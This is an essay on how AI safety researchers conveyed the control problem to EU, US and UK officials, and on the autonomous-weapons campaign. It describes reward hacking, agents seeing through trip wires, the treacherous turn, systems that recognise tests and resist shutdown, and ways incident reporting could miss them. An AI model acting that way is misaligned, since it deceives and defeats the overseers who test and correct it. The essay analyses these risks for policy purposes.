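Engineers usually make things safe by noticing failures, finding the causes and repairing them. Machine learning makes this harder, whether or not a system is superintelligent. As *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) explains, the usual methods of software safety depend on an explicitly programmed control structure, which AI systems that learn their behaviour lack.

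The superintelligence argument adds that a machine may resist being corrected. The cleaning robot in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" rarely does, so when it breaks a vase, someone can notice the damage, switch the robot off and change its reward.

Amodei and colleagues recognized this difference. They wrote that reward hacking might not occur in the simple systems of the time, or that developers could correct it without much harm. For instance, a company whose advertising system has a faulty feedback loop loses some revenue until it replaces the system. But an agent that has found an easy way to get reward "won't be inclined to stop". They also proposed trip wires, weaknesses that designers deliberately leave in a system so they can stop it as soon as it exploits one, but warned that a sufficiently capable agent might "see through" the trip wire and do less obvious harm instead.

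This is essentially the treacherous turn, but it takes up only one sentence, at the end of a list of ten remedies. The paper also briefly mentions the problem of a machine that prevents people from shutting it down. An official who knew only the robot and the names of the five problems would have missed both points.

Specialists differed over what *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was about. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls it a landmark in a field that "focuses on long-term risks" from AGI. By contrast, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the paper's five problems to real cases and looks for aspects that current frameworks don't adequately address. People with quite different dangers in mind could therefore discuss the same five problems. This was useful for building alliances, but an official could also agree with a safety researcher without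 knowing what the researcher was worried about.

A later set of terms had the same ambiguity. Ortega and Maini, writing about DeepMind's safety research in 2018, divided AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) illustrates these with a robotic vacuum cleaner. The vacuum has a specification problem if it is rewarded for collecting dirt and learns to puncture its bag and collect the same dirt again. It has a robustness problem if it breaks an unfamiliar vase. Assurance concerns whether people can understand the system and safely turn it off, which is a large part of the control problem, although the word suggests routine paperwork.

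### The European consultations

The European Commission published a White Paper on AI on 19 February 2020 and asked for comments. The paper proposed mandatory requirements for high-risk AI, which the Commission would identify mostly by sector and use.

The Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, found a gap in that approach in its *Consultation on the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The Commission wanted to regulate sectors where significant risks "can be expected to occur". An AI system in a nuclear power plant might never be expected to fail, but one failure could be terrible. The centre therefore asked the Commission to define risk by the severity of the harm as well as its likelihood.

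The centre's other main example was the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacted to each other and briefly wiped about a trillion dollars off the US stock market. Prices soon recovered, partly because regulators had required automatic "circuit breakers" after the crash of 1987. The centre warned that a similar failure in defence or cybersecurity might be irreversible, which came close to saying that people may not get a second attempt. It asked for tests that reproduce how systems interact. However, trading programs do not try to disable the circuit breakers, and the centre did not discuss a system that would.

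Superintelligence appears in the submission only in the title of a paper by Bostrom and two co-authors, which the centre cited in a footnote to an uncontroversial sentence about leaving room for future developments. The centre also presented a form of alignment as consumer protection. People may assume that a virtual assistant's advice serves their interests when it serves the company that sells it, so the centre wanted companies to disclose such conflicts. This is a real problem, but it differs from the control problem because the assistant is doing what its makers want.

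In *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI* (2020), Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared AI with bridges and power plants. They thought it made no sense for a self-driving car to meet weaker standards than the bridge it crosses. They wanted independent centres to test high-risk systems before sale, and to test those already in use. They also wanted a system to stop operating if its inputs or outputs left a predefined "safe" range. They asked developers to keep records of incidents, and listed "reward hacking" as an example without explaining it.

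The response comes closest to the control problem in a list of possible risks, where advanced systems that are "difficult to understand and control" appear between failures of infrastructure and economic disruption. It mentions neither AGI nor extinction. CSER published the response, but the people who wrote it named four other institutions when introducing themselves. They may only have been giving their main affiliations, and some of them did name CSER in a submission the following year.

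Belfield and colleagues cited Volkswagen, presumably because of its diesel scandal, to argue that companies should not assess themselves. Volkswagen had programmed cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. Belfield and colleagues used the case only to show that companies cheat, though it would also have been an excellent way to explain the treacherous turn to European officials, who knew the case well.

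Their academic work that year was nearly as guarded as the submission, at least where the two overlapped. Several of the submission's proposals came from *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 report Belfield co-wrote. It recommended audit trails, records of computing power and payments to people who find safety faults. Researchers had already put these ideas in a form officials could use, so the submission needed little further adaptation.

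The European Commission proposed the AI Act, an EU-wide law, on 21 April 2021. That August, Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021), in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation*, described themselves as researchers on "the long-term societal impacts of AI". They wanted a European database of "AI safety incidents" and an easier way to add new kinds of high-risk system to the law. They also suggested that the article on accuracy and robustness mention "specification, assurance and alignment". That wording might have required developers to consider whether people could control a system, but legislators would have had to read the technical literature to know this.

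Clarke and colleagues did not mention AGI or catastrophe in their submission to the Commission. One of them, Matthijs Maas, was also the lead author of CSER's September 2021 response to the Cabinet Office, which named unaligned AGI as a possible cause of human extinction. The two submissions appeared about seven weeks apart. Maas's views need not have changed between them, since the Commission had asked for comments on a draft law, not on existential risk.

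### Why they wanted rules for general-purpose AI

Clarke and colleagues also identified a problem with regulating AI by its use. If a company adapted GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, to help with legal or medical decisions, the draft did not make clear whether OpenAI or that company would have to meet the requirements. Clarke and colleagues urged the Commission to settle this before such systems dominated the market. Belfield and colleagues had already asked in 2020 for duties on suppliers of multi-purpose components because AI was becoming more general. The Centre for the Governance of AI had asked how the rules would treat systems that work across several sectors.

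The Future of Life Institute (FLI) made the fullest case to EU lawmakers. Its *Future Proofing The AI Act* (2022) argued that one flaw in a general-purpose system could affect many products that depend on it. For example, a system's anti-Muslim bias might end up in news articles, teaching materials and chatbots before the small companies using the system noticed. FLI's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) added that the law had to be ready for rapid progress. According to Open Future's *Future of Life Institute’s paper on GPAI* (2022), FLI also argued that general-purpose systems can spread to new areas "much faster than the EU can adopt new acts". FLI therefore wanted the Act to cover these systems by default and make their creators share responsibility for safety.

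Regulating general-purpose systems was a good way to prepare for more capable AI without having to predict it. Generality distinguishes AGI from other AI, so a law on general-purpose systems could also apply to AGI, and a legislator concerned about biased chatbots could support it. This approach resembles Owen Cotton-Barratt's advice to MPs in 2016 that rules should survive radical improvements in the technology.

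The argument also attracted allies who could support it without believing in superintelligence. In October 2022, FLI published an open letter in which ten civil society organisations, including the digital rights groups EDRi and Access Now, asked for duties on providers of general-purpose AI (Open Future, *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI*, 2022).

The bias example shows how far a mistake can spread, but not why it might be hard to correct. Researchers found the bias by testing the system, which did nothing to hide it. Lawmakers could accept the whole argument and still expect testing to find the worst faults.

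### The American risk framework

In 2021, NIST, the US standards agency, asked for comments on a planned voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote more openly to NIST about extreme risks than its bias example for European lawmakers would suggest. In the first comment of its *Response to the request for Information*, FLI asked NIST to consider "catastrophic or even existential risks". It wrote that misaligned incentives in powerful systems might "endanger the sustainability of human life", and cited Stuart Russell and a 2020 paper on "human existential safety" that Andrew Critch co-wrote. It also warned about systems that "recursively self-improve", the idea behind Good's intelligence explosion.

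NIST had asked a broad question about the greatest challenges in managing AI risk, so FLI began with existential risk. It still used near-term examples, such as self-driving cars that rarely fail individually but are so numerous that many fail, and recommendation systems that radicalise perhaps 0.1% of users. FLI asked NIST to measure how general a system is, collect confidential incident reports and set safety requirements for government research funding.

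Anthony Barrett and five colleagues at UC Berkeley (2021), two of them from Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, divided the risks into three groups: threats to democracy and security, threats to human rights and wellbeing, and global catastrophes. They quoted a definition of global catastrophe that mentions millions of deaths or trillions of dollars in losses. They wrote that advanced AI might cause one in the longer term because it would become harder to control safely as it became more capable. That claim contradicts the usual expectation that a technology becomes safer as it improves, and it is probably the best short statement of the control problem in these submissions.

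The Berkeley researchers referred NIST to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for a definition of safety. The paper mentions trip wires that a machine recognizes, but NIST would have had to look for that passage. The researchers also asked for standard incident-reporting templates and a quick assessment of how general each system is, followed by closer scrutiny of the few that score highly.

The Berkeley submission complicates the simple story that people hid their real views from officials. Thomas Gilbert, who wrote it with Barrett and others, also co-wrote a paper that year on vague definitions in AI development and the need to consult the people it affects. The submission is more direct about catastrophe than those topics would suggest.

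NIST's Concept Paper of December 2021 repeated some of FLI's language, including its description of effects as "long-term, low probability, systemic, and high impact". But where FLI had written of catastrophic or even existential risks, NIST wrote of "costly outcomes or catastrophic risks". NIST kept the need to align "ever more powerful" systems but left out FLI's mention of general AI.

The passage was missing from the Initial Draft of March 2022. In *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, Schuett and Anderljung (2022) asked NIST to restore it. Both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, by then independent of the university. They explained the alignment problem and cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as part of their evidence that researchers were worried about catastrophe. They wanted NIST to make alignment one of the framework's guiding principles,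 and wrote that it could call the principle "Specification" if it didn't like the name. This is a small but clear case of adaptation, because they explained the idea and then offered officials a less contentious word for it.

| Submission | Testing and reporting | General-purpose AI | Catastrophe or AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Governance of AI, EU, June 2020 | Independent tests, testing research, incident database | Clear rules for systems that cross sectors | Catastrophe, with a nuclear plant as the example |
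| Belfield and colleagues, EU, June 2020 | Independent tests, records of incidents and computing power | Duties on suppliers of components | Neither, but systems "difficult to understand and control" |
| Clarke and colleagues, EU, August 2021 | Incident database, monitoring of AI progress | Rules before such systems dominate the market | Neither |
| Future of Life Institute, NIST, 2021 | Confidential incident reports, attempts to break systems | A measure of generality | Existential risk, general AI and self-improvement |
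| UC Berkeley, NIST, September 2021 | Incident templates, independent audits | A quick assessment of generality | Global catastrophe, with control harder as AI improves |
| Schuett and Anderljung, NIST, April 2022 | Internal audit, use of incident databases | Attention to faults that spread to other products | Catastrophe, with AGI in a footnote |

### How much of the argument reached officials

The submissions to NIST were more explicit about catastrophe, but they mostly presented it as a low-probability event. This suits risk managers, who have methods for rare disasters. But Bostrom had called catastrophe a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion. Schuett and Anderljung wrote that catastrophic risks deserve attention "even if" their likelihood is low, which leaves open how likely they are, but a hurried official would probably still have assumed they were rare.

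Most of the remedies also assumed that people would see the problem. An incident database can record only incidents that somebody notices. Independent testing can catch a careless company, but an unsafe machine may pass if it recognises the test. FLI asked for monitoring to find "precursor safety problems", but the worst systems might not show any. Later in its submission to NIST, FLI said that AI systems are "not intrinsically self-interested". This is consistent with Bostrom, but a reader who had not heard of instrumental convergence could easily conclude that a machine would have no reason to resist being switched off.

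The remedies were still useful. Better tests would find many ordinary faults, and incident reports might reveal early, clumsy attempts by machines to evade control. The Centre for the Governance of AI asked for interpretability research, which might eventually let people examine a system's reasoning instead of relying on its behaviour. Its main arguments to the Commission were that this research would make a system's outputs easier to predict and help people who sue over AI accidents.

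A separate name for the control problem might have helped. When NIST was preparing guidance on generative AI, MIRI's *Comments on NIST AI RMF* (2024) asked the agency to list misalignment as its own category of risk.

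## Why were autonomous weapons used as a way in?

Some of the people who worried about superintelligence also campaigned for a ban on small armed drones, although the two dangers are different. A swarm of these drones could kill thousands of people without superhuman intelligence. The drones would have to recognise faces and avoid walls, but would otherwise follow their owners' orders. The superintelligence argument concerns a machine that is much more intelligent than its owners and does something they never wanted.

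One attraction was that governments had been meeting in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons since 2014. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members can restrict or prohibit particular weapons. Scientists who wanted to talk to diplomats about machines and human control could reach them through these meetings.

Stuart Russell, whose account of the control problem Nate Soares sent to the White House, was the most prominent of these campaigners. He seems to have joined because of the weapons themselves, not just as a pretext for discussing superintelligence, though this relies on his own recollection. In Zeta Alpha's interview *Why cheap autonomous weapons shouldn't be conceived*, he recalls telling Human Rights Watch, which wanted a ban, that he didn't really agree with its arguments. He supported a ban anyway because an attacker could launch the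 weapons in swarms large enough to amount to weapons of mass destruction.

### Russell's presentation in Geneva

Russell spoke to representatives from 90 countries on 13 April 2015, and a campaigner who was there described the talk in The New Atlantis (2015). Russell said that machines had matched people at recognising faces and a thousand categories of object, and had surpassed them at controlling aircraft in flight. He showed a clip of small quadcopters building something together under computer control. He regretted that the metal killer from *The Terminator* had come to represent the whole subject, because it would be "embarrassingly slow, inaccurate, and ineffective" compared with what engineers could soon build. He said that a small drone can't carry much, but that a gram of shaped explosive would pierce a skull.

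He then complained that the talks dealt only with whether the weapons of the next few years would be acceptable. He wanted the diplomats to ask where the arms race would end and whether people would want to live with the result. According to The New Atlantis, he also mentioned "long-term concerns about the controllability of artificial intelligence" and asked whether we should begin by arming it, given those concerns.

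This was Russell's most direct link between the two subjects in Geneva. The argument doesn't depend on a timeline, since anyone who doubts that people will always control AI has a reason not to give it weapons. A ban is less convincing as a defence against superintelligence, because Yudkowsky's imagined AI acquires its own overwhelming technology, and withholding drones from it would not help much. A ban would do more good against earlier, clumsier systems that malfunctioned while armed.

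The remark may also have made little impression. Wareham (2015), who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, did not mention it when summarizing Russell's talk in the campaign's *Report on Activities*, but did note his practical points. Russell thought autonomy was easy to define and that inspectors could examine a weapon's software or hardware to see whether it allowed meaningful human control. He said a ban would not hold back useful AI, and that his profession's reputation would suffer if its members kept quiet.

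At least one government may have connected autonomous weapons with superintelligence. The New Atlantis reported that China's opening statement noted warnings by Russell and Stephen Hawking about out-of-control "superintelligent" AI. But the article's author admitted missing most of the opening statements, and Wareham's summary of China's mentions only "cold-blooded killing", arms control and the strategic balance. The evidence from Ireland is better. Wareham records that on the second day its delegation asked whether a weapon could learn something with unintended consequences and whether machine learning was itself dangerous, which are questions close to the control problem.

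### Weapons that obey

That September, the World Economic Forum published an essay by Russell in a series based on its conference sessions. The question on the page for Russell (2015), in *What if*, is what would happen if machine intelligence went beyond its creators' control, but Russell's text is entirely about weapons.

He disputed the claim that autonomous weapons would eventually save civilians by choosing targets better than soldiers do. Its proponents assume, he wrote, that armies would use the weapons exactly where they now use soldiers, which is like assuming that cruise missiles would only replace spears. He expected quite different uses. For example, large vehicles could carry millions of insect-sized robots into a city, with a lethality comparable to that of nuclear weapons.

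Russell also answered Americans who wanted to keep their freedom of action. He argued that if the United States kept it, every other country would too, and compared the result to a road where all drivers insist on driving on both sides. His preferred precedent was Richard Nixon's decision in 1969 to renounce biological weapons. A report had persuaded Nixon that a biological arms race would give many other countries weapons that threatened the United States, so renouncing them was a form of self-defence.

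Russell's work on control in the same years dealt with a different kind of failure, in which a machine's objectives don't match what people want. Both the passage that Soares quoted and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell helped to develop, address this problem. Neither is much use against the weapons in his essay, because their owners want them to kill people who fit a description. Solving the control problem might make such weapons worse, since they would carry out a dictator's wishes more reliably. A weapons treaty also wouldn't address failures like Russell's example of a polluting factory controller.

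With both autonomous weapons and superintelligence, people may hand decisions to machines too early because they fear a rival will do it first. Soares gave the White House this risk as a reason to discourage a race towards advanced AI, and campaigners against autonomous weapons used it to argue for a treaty.

### The open letter of July 2015

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) mainly warns of an arms race. The institute released it on 28 July at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires. The letter was Russell's idea, according to GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015).

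The signatories wrote that autonomous weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades", and that a global arms race was virtually inevitable if any major power pushed ahead with them. Unlike nuclear weapons, they would not need expensive or scarce materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them, and they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". The signatories expected the weapons to reach the black market, and through it terrorists, dictators, and warlords bent on ethnic cleansing. They asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control".

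This is a good argument against starting the race, but a ban is also harder to enforce when the weapons are cheap. Russell addressed this problem two years later in an interview with Crowder (2017) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Chemical weapons are easy to make too, he said, yet the treaty against them has stopped anyone from mass-producing them. Someone who builds a few dozen armed drones may as well use human pilots, and needs autonomy only to launch tens of thousands. So a treaty that stopped large-scale production would prevent most of the harm even if some people broke it.

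The letter doesn't mention superintelligence or extinction, although several people known for those concerns signed it. CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015) lists as signatories the centre's co-founders Jaan Tallinn and Huw Price, and its advisers Hawking, Elon Musk and Russell. Early on, the Future of Life Institute counted 20,171 signatures, 2,981 of them from AI and robotics researchers.

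So many researchers would probably not have signed a letter about superintelligence in 2015, given how sceptical Stephen Smith said the field was. The weapons letter also appealed to researchers' interests by comparing them with chemists and biologists who had supported bans on weapons based on their own sciences, and by warning that AI weapons could cause a public backlash against the field. People who disagreed about the distant future could sign for the same reasons. But a government could not have learned from the letter that some signatories also worried about machines that no army controlled.

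### "Quite a separate issue"

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee discussed how autonomous weapons related to broader concerns about AI on 24 May 2016, when it questioned Richard Moyes of Article 36 alongside Owen Cotton-Barratt. During the first panel, Jim Dowd had already asked whether the hostility to autonomous weapons reflected a wider public fear of creating something "we may not be able to control". Philip Nelson replied that driverless cars in California had fewer accidents than ordinary ones.

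Nicola Blackwood, the chair, asked Moyes whether Hawking's warning about AI helped the debate. Moyes said his work concerned sensors and algorithms in near-future weapons, which was in many respects "quite a separate issue" from general intelligence. Blackwood replied that the principles were the same.

Moyes was probably closer to the truth, at least about the word "control". He explained "meaningful human control" with three cases. In the first, a commander picks the exact object the weapon will strike. In the second, the commander picks a type of object within a certain area. In the third, the weapon carries a long list of possible targets and roams widely for a long time, so the commander can't predict where it will use force. Control weakens from one case to the next because the commander knows less about what will happen. In the academic argument, people lose control because the machine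 has the wrong goals and a reason to resist correction, neither of which Moyes's weapons have.

Blackwood also had a point, because both problems involve deciding what people should never delegate. Tania Mathias asked whether autonomous weapons had any benefits, such as fewer deaths from friendly fire. Moyes said that sensors and computers could make attacks more accurate as long as a person chose the target. Cotton-Barratt said that letting machines decide to take lives "may be a natural bright line", and that it might be better in the long run not to cross it, even if crossing it looked beneficial in the short term. He added that the issue was complicated and that he was not sure.

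If the law lets machines kill once they are accurate enough, every improvement in AI brings them closer to having permission. A bright-line rule that people must make the decision would still apply however much AI improved, which fits his advice that laws should be robust to radical progress. He soon applied a similar principle to important decisions outside war.

Chris Green tested the limits of such a rule by asking about machines that only restrain people, like the dead man's handle that stops a train. Moyes said he would struggle to object to a weapon that switched itself off on seeing a red cross on a nearby vehicle, though he warned of a slippery slope. A rule against machines deciding to kill can easily allow for such cases. Its bigger weakness as a protection against superintelligence is that an AI like the one Yudkowsky describes would kill people as a side effect, without setting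 out to.

### What a treaty could teach

Campaigners could also hope that a weapons treaty would set a precedent. One of the topics listed for the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021) is the governance of autonomous weapons as "norm setting for global AI issues". If governments can't agree to limit a weapon that most of them say they don't want, they will probably find it much harder to limit a technology that promises enormous wealth.

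A treaty on autonomous weapons would be only a partial precedent for limits on superintelligence. Russell's favourite examples were the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and blinding lasers, and he stressed that civilian research in those fields had continued, whereas a limit on superintelligence might have to apply to the research itself. If the talks on autonomous weapons failed, diplomats who had spent years on them might be less willing to attempt a harder agreement.

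The campaign did give AI scientists and diplomats practice in working together. Russell told the Geneva meeting that his colleagues were ready to help. The exchange went both ways. Wareham records that Heather Roff, of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, spoke about autonomous weapons at the Future of Life Institute's conference in Puerto Rico in 2015. This benefit is modest but fairly certain, and it did not depend on getting a treaty.

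People could also lose control of weapons without superintelligence. The author in The New Atlantis warned of a "flash war", in which rival countries' automated systems react to each other faster than people can intervene, as trading programs did in the flash crash of 2010. Paul Scharre, who had helped to write US policy on autonomous weapons, told the Geneva meeting that countries would keep their algorithms secret, so none would know how an opponent's systems would respond. Even if every machine followed its owners' instructions perfectly, the result could be something nobody wanted. This is perhaps the most useful argument for linking the subjects when addressing officials, because they can picture such a loss of control happening with ordinary software.

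### A fictional film against science fiction

Two years after complaining about *The Terminator*, Russell presented a science-fiction film, *Slaughterbots*, in Geneva on 13 November 2017, at an event that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots held during the UN talks (Cussins, 2017, *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN*). In the film, which runs just under eight minutes, the head of a fictional company shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises faces and blows open a mannequin's skull. The film then shows a world where such weapons are cheap and widespread. Russell appears at the end to warn that "the window to act is closing fast" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2017).

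Russell told Crowder that he made the film because explanations had failed. A very senior US defence official had assured him, "with a straight face", that experts saw no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet. Russell had been trying to warn people about scale. He said that Google can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because its software repeats the same step for each one, and that killing would work the same way once machines could do it alone. So he wrote a one-page outline, a production company turned it into a script, and the Future of Life Institute paid for the film.

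The film was therefore meant to replace one fictional picture with another. Its drones are not conscious and don't rebel. Russell said that building them would take good engineering but no research breakthroughs, and guessed that a wartime crash programme could do it in under two years. Drones that worked only half the time would be enough. Fiction was a defensible choice, because diplomats had seen plenty of films about robots that turn on people, and a list of technical specifications was unlikely to displace that image.

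It didn't convince everyone. When the institute released a sequel in 2021, Jones (2021) acknowledged in *Special Newsletter* that some people had called the original unrealistic. Wright notes in *Should we fear the rise of drone assassins* that others accused it of scaremongering, though he considered it a wake-up call. Russell continued to distinguish the weapons from fiction. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he called the phrase "killer robots" misleading and said that the weapons already existed.

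The conversation with the defence official also shows a risk of this approach. Russell wanted a treaty for other reasons, so he needed the official to stop thinking about machines that escape control. But he was worried about that too, and had said so in Geneva. An official who accepted the correction might well conclude that serious scientists didn't worry about it.

### Objections to the campaign

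Some critics thought the campaign might alienate defence officials, whose cooperation any agreement on advanced military AI would need. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Russell told Crowder that it upset the Americans "terribly" when campaigners called the weapons drones, because they didn't want their remotely piloted aircraft drawn into the treaty talks. Another objection, made in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, was that countries which accepted a ban would give up technology that might decide a future war. That objection is about policy and doesn't show that officials stopped listening to AI scientists.

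To reduce the friction, Russell said he had no wish to ban military AI and listed uses he accepted, including intelligence analysis, logistics and missile defence. He could also imagine a partial treaty that banned weapons aimed at people but allowed autonomy in submarine warfare or aerial combat. Trager went further in *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons* and proposed preventing the spread of the weapons, since the major powers would not agree to give them up.

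Some people worried about existential risk also resisted the focus on autonomous weapons. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute wrote *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk* because he had the impression that parts of the effective altruism movement, which funds much of the work on existential risk, doubted that autonomous weapons mattered much. One commenter replied that the institute assumed some legislation would help and had not shown that it would do more good than harm. Bogosian, writing on the movement's forum, disputed the claim that countries will fight more wars if they risk fewer soldiers, since the same reasoning would count against body armour and medics. Neither objection refutes Russell's argument about mass killing.

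Founders Pledge argues in its *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report* that military AI could make war between great powers more likely and nuclear deterrence less stable, which is a better reason for the movement to care. Either could lead to a global catastrophe without a superintelligent machine. On this view, the weapons are a serious risk in themselves, and the campaign would be worth running even if it taught officials nothing about the control problem.

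In 2017, Russell estimated that the chance of a ban on autonomous weapons within ten years was less than 50%. In November 2026, members of the convention agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on these weapons but not to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

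## What did governments take from the evidence?

Official reports cited AI safety researchers a fair number of times between 2016 and 2021, though a citation did not necessarily mean agreement. The researchers did win some agreement, but government action before 2023 is much harder to find, and harder still to trace to anything they submitted.

### The White House report of 2016

The White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* on 12 October 2016, less than three months after the deadline for responses. MIRI reprinted the report's main passages on general AI, which are franker than most of the submissions. Officials described an intelligence explosion and a "dystopian vision" of it in which people would be "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst".

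Soares, Bostrom and Price had all left extinction out of their responses, so officials had presumably met the idea elsewhere. The officials linked it to science fiction and recent statements by "influential industry leaders", probably meaning Elon Musk. They contrasted it with a more positive view of intelligent systems as helpers and teammates, which they said many researchers held.

In 2016, officials accepted what they called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades". Elsewhere they cited a survey in which half the respondents gave human-level AI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, which matches Müller and Bostrom's figure. The two statements are compatible, since 2040 was 24 years away, but a reader who saw only the first would probably have expected a longer wait.

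The report's main conclusion was that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". Officials argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. They said it should deal with existing security, privacy and safety risks, and invest in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

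With this argument, officials did not have to decide who was right. It assumes that dealing with today's risks also prepares people for later ones. But Andrew Critch had warned the White House that some problems of controlling superintelligent AI would not appear in near-term technology, and that solving them would depend entirely on research.

President Obama made a similar point in an interview with *Wired*. He thought it prudent to look for benchmarks that would show general intelligence "developing on the horizon". If it took three or five decades, he said, future generations would be able to "see it coming and figure it out". He was assuming that the last stage would be slow and visible. Good's intelligence explosion and Bostrom's treacherous turn are reasons to doubt that assumption.

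The White House report also discussed the problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and cited a MIRI paper on the record of famous AI predictions. The citations show that officials had read work by safety researchers, but not that the submissions led them to it. Google and its research company X had recommended "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in their own responses.

MIRI called the result "very promising" and the recommendations on AGI "reasonable". It had asked for research and no broad regulation. The officials had endorsed research but said superintelligence should not drive policy.

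### The Commons report of the same day

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) also came out on 12 October. In a short paragraph near the beginning, the MPs cited evidence from Huw Price and the Royal Society that general AI did not exist yet and that people still disagreed about when, or whether, anyone would achieve it. They then quoted Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and two other scientists, who had written that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction was "potentially our worst mistake ever". The MPs did not explain why the mistake would be so bad, and they gave no dates there, although Owen Cotton-Barratt had supplied some in May.

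The MPs discussed the control problem under the heading "Verification and validation". They mentioned that DeepMind and Oxford academics were working on a "kill switch", code that would let people interrupt a system repeatedly without the system learning to avoid interruption. Bostrom had recommended this research to the White House under the name "interruptibility". The MPs gave "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" one sentence. They presented both the kill switch and the paper as examples of a general need to check that software works as its makers intend, so a reader would not learn why a machine might try to stop people from switching it off.

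The committee agreed with Cotton-Barratt that Britain was world-leading in studying these questions, perhaps the easiest of his points for a British committee to accept. The MPs quoted him, named the centres in Oxford and Cambridge as proof, and repeated "world-leading" as their own conclusion.

The MPs thought it "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations" but wanted careful scrutiny of AI to begin immediately. They recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence to set out principles and advise the government on "any regulation required on limits to its progression". Read literally, this goes beyond anything safety researchers had asked the committee for, because limiting AI's progress would restrict the technology itself. The MPs did not elaborate, and may have meant only limits on how people use AI.

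### "Far more mundane"

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which heard from Bostrom in October 2017, published its report, *AI in the UK*, in April 2018. The committee said it had discussed superintelligent machines and believed the real opportunities and risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". It also thought many of the hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality".

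The peers had therefore considered superintelligence and decided against making it a priority, despite having received a written warning. According to The Entrepreneurs Network (2018), a London think tank that criticised the report within days, Bostrom "didn't go into the risks" as a witness, but his institute's written evidence was explicit about long-term safety. The think tank wanted the Lords to follow up the institute's offer of help.

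The peers did cite safety researchers. Footnote 9 refers to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report that 26 experts, including staff of the Future of Humanity Institute and CSER, had published two months earlier. The footnote supports an imaginary scene in which someone receives a fake email in her partner's writing style.

The peers also recommended that funding bodies make AI researchers show that they had considered how others might misuse their work. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* had made a similar case, so it may have influenced the peers. They thought AI-specific regulation "not appropriate at this stage" and called for a global summit on norms for AI.

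When the Lords debated the report on 19 November 2018, CSER's co-founder Martin Rees, a member of the House, could choose his own subject and had a chance to make the case that the committee had set aside. In *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate*, he called the report "timely and balanced" and spoke about unexplained decisions on prison and surgery, facial recognition, fake videos and jobs. He also summarised *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* and described its focus as near-term. His only question to the minister was whether robots' earnings could pay for Scandinavian levels of welfare.

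In one passage, Rees mentioned machines that might surpass people. He said computers learn from millions of examples, but can only learn about human behaviour by watching real people, which is slow. He thought machines might never overcome that barrier, but if they did, their faster thoughts and reactions could "give them advantages over us". He did not say what they might do with those advantages. He then contrasted the optimism of DeepMind's staff with the view of Rodney Brooks, who thought such projections would remain science fiction for a long time.

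Nobody had limited Rees to the coming decade or asked him about driverless cars, though members debating a report naturally follow its contents. His speech contradicts the idea that researchers were always frank when officials let them choose what to discuss.

### The sentence on AGI in the British strategy

Three years later, the British government went further than the Lords had. Its *National AI Strategy* (2021) said, "The government takes the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence ..." "Non-aligned" is the safety researchers' term and refers to the control problem, so the sentence can't be read as a concern only about criminals using AGI.

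Ministers wrote of "unforeseeable changes", which could include extinction but could also describe a difficult decade for the labour market. They did not write that such a system might kill anyone. In the next sentence they turned to risks "here and now", such as deepfakes and attacks on infrastructure. The passage comes in the last few pages of a document about making Britain a "global AI superpower" with "the most pro-innovation regulatory environment in the world".

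The strategy did commit the government to establishing "horizon scanning functions" within six months to increase its awareness of AI safety. The Office for AI would coordinate work across government to assess long-term risks and whether officials had enough technical expertise. Ministers also promised to work with defence, national security and leading researchers to learn how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks", but listed this under actions for the "next 12 months and beyond".

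All of these are promises to find out more, and none required developers to do anything. Finding out more was reasonable for a government with little expertise, and researchers had been requesting it.

The strategy gives no source for the sentence, so it is hard to say who got it included. The government credited its AI Council, an advisory group drawn from industry, universities and the public sector, with a "central role in gathering evidence", including a survey run with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge had been using the term with officials for years, and some of them could have supplied it through the survey or in private, but this is a guess.

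### What happened to three requests

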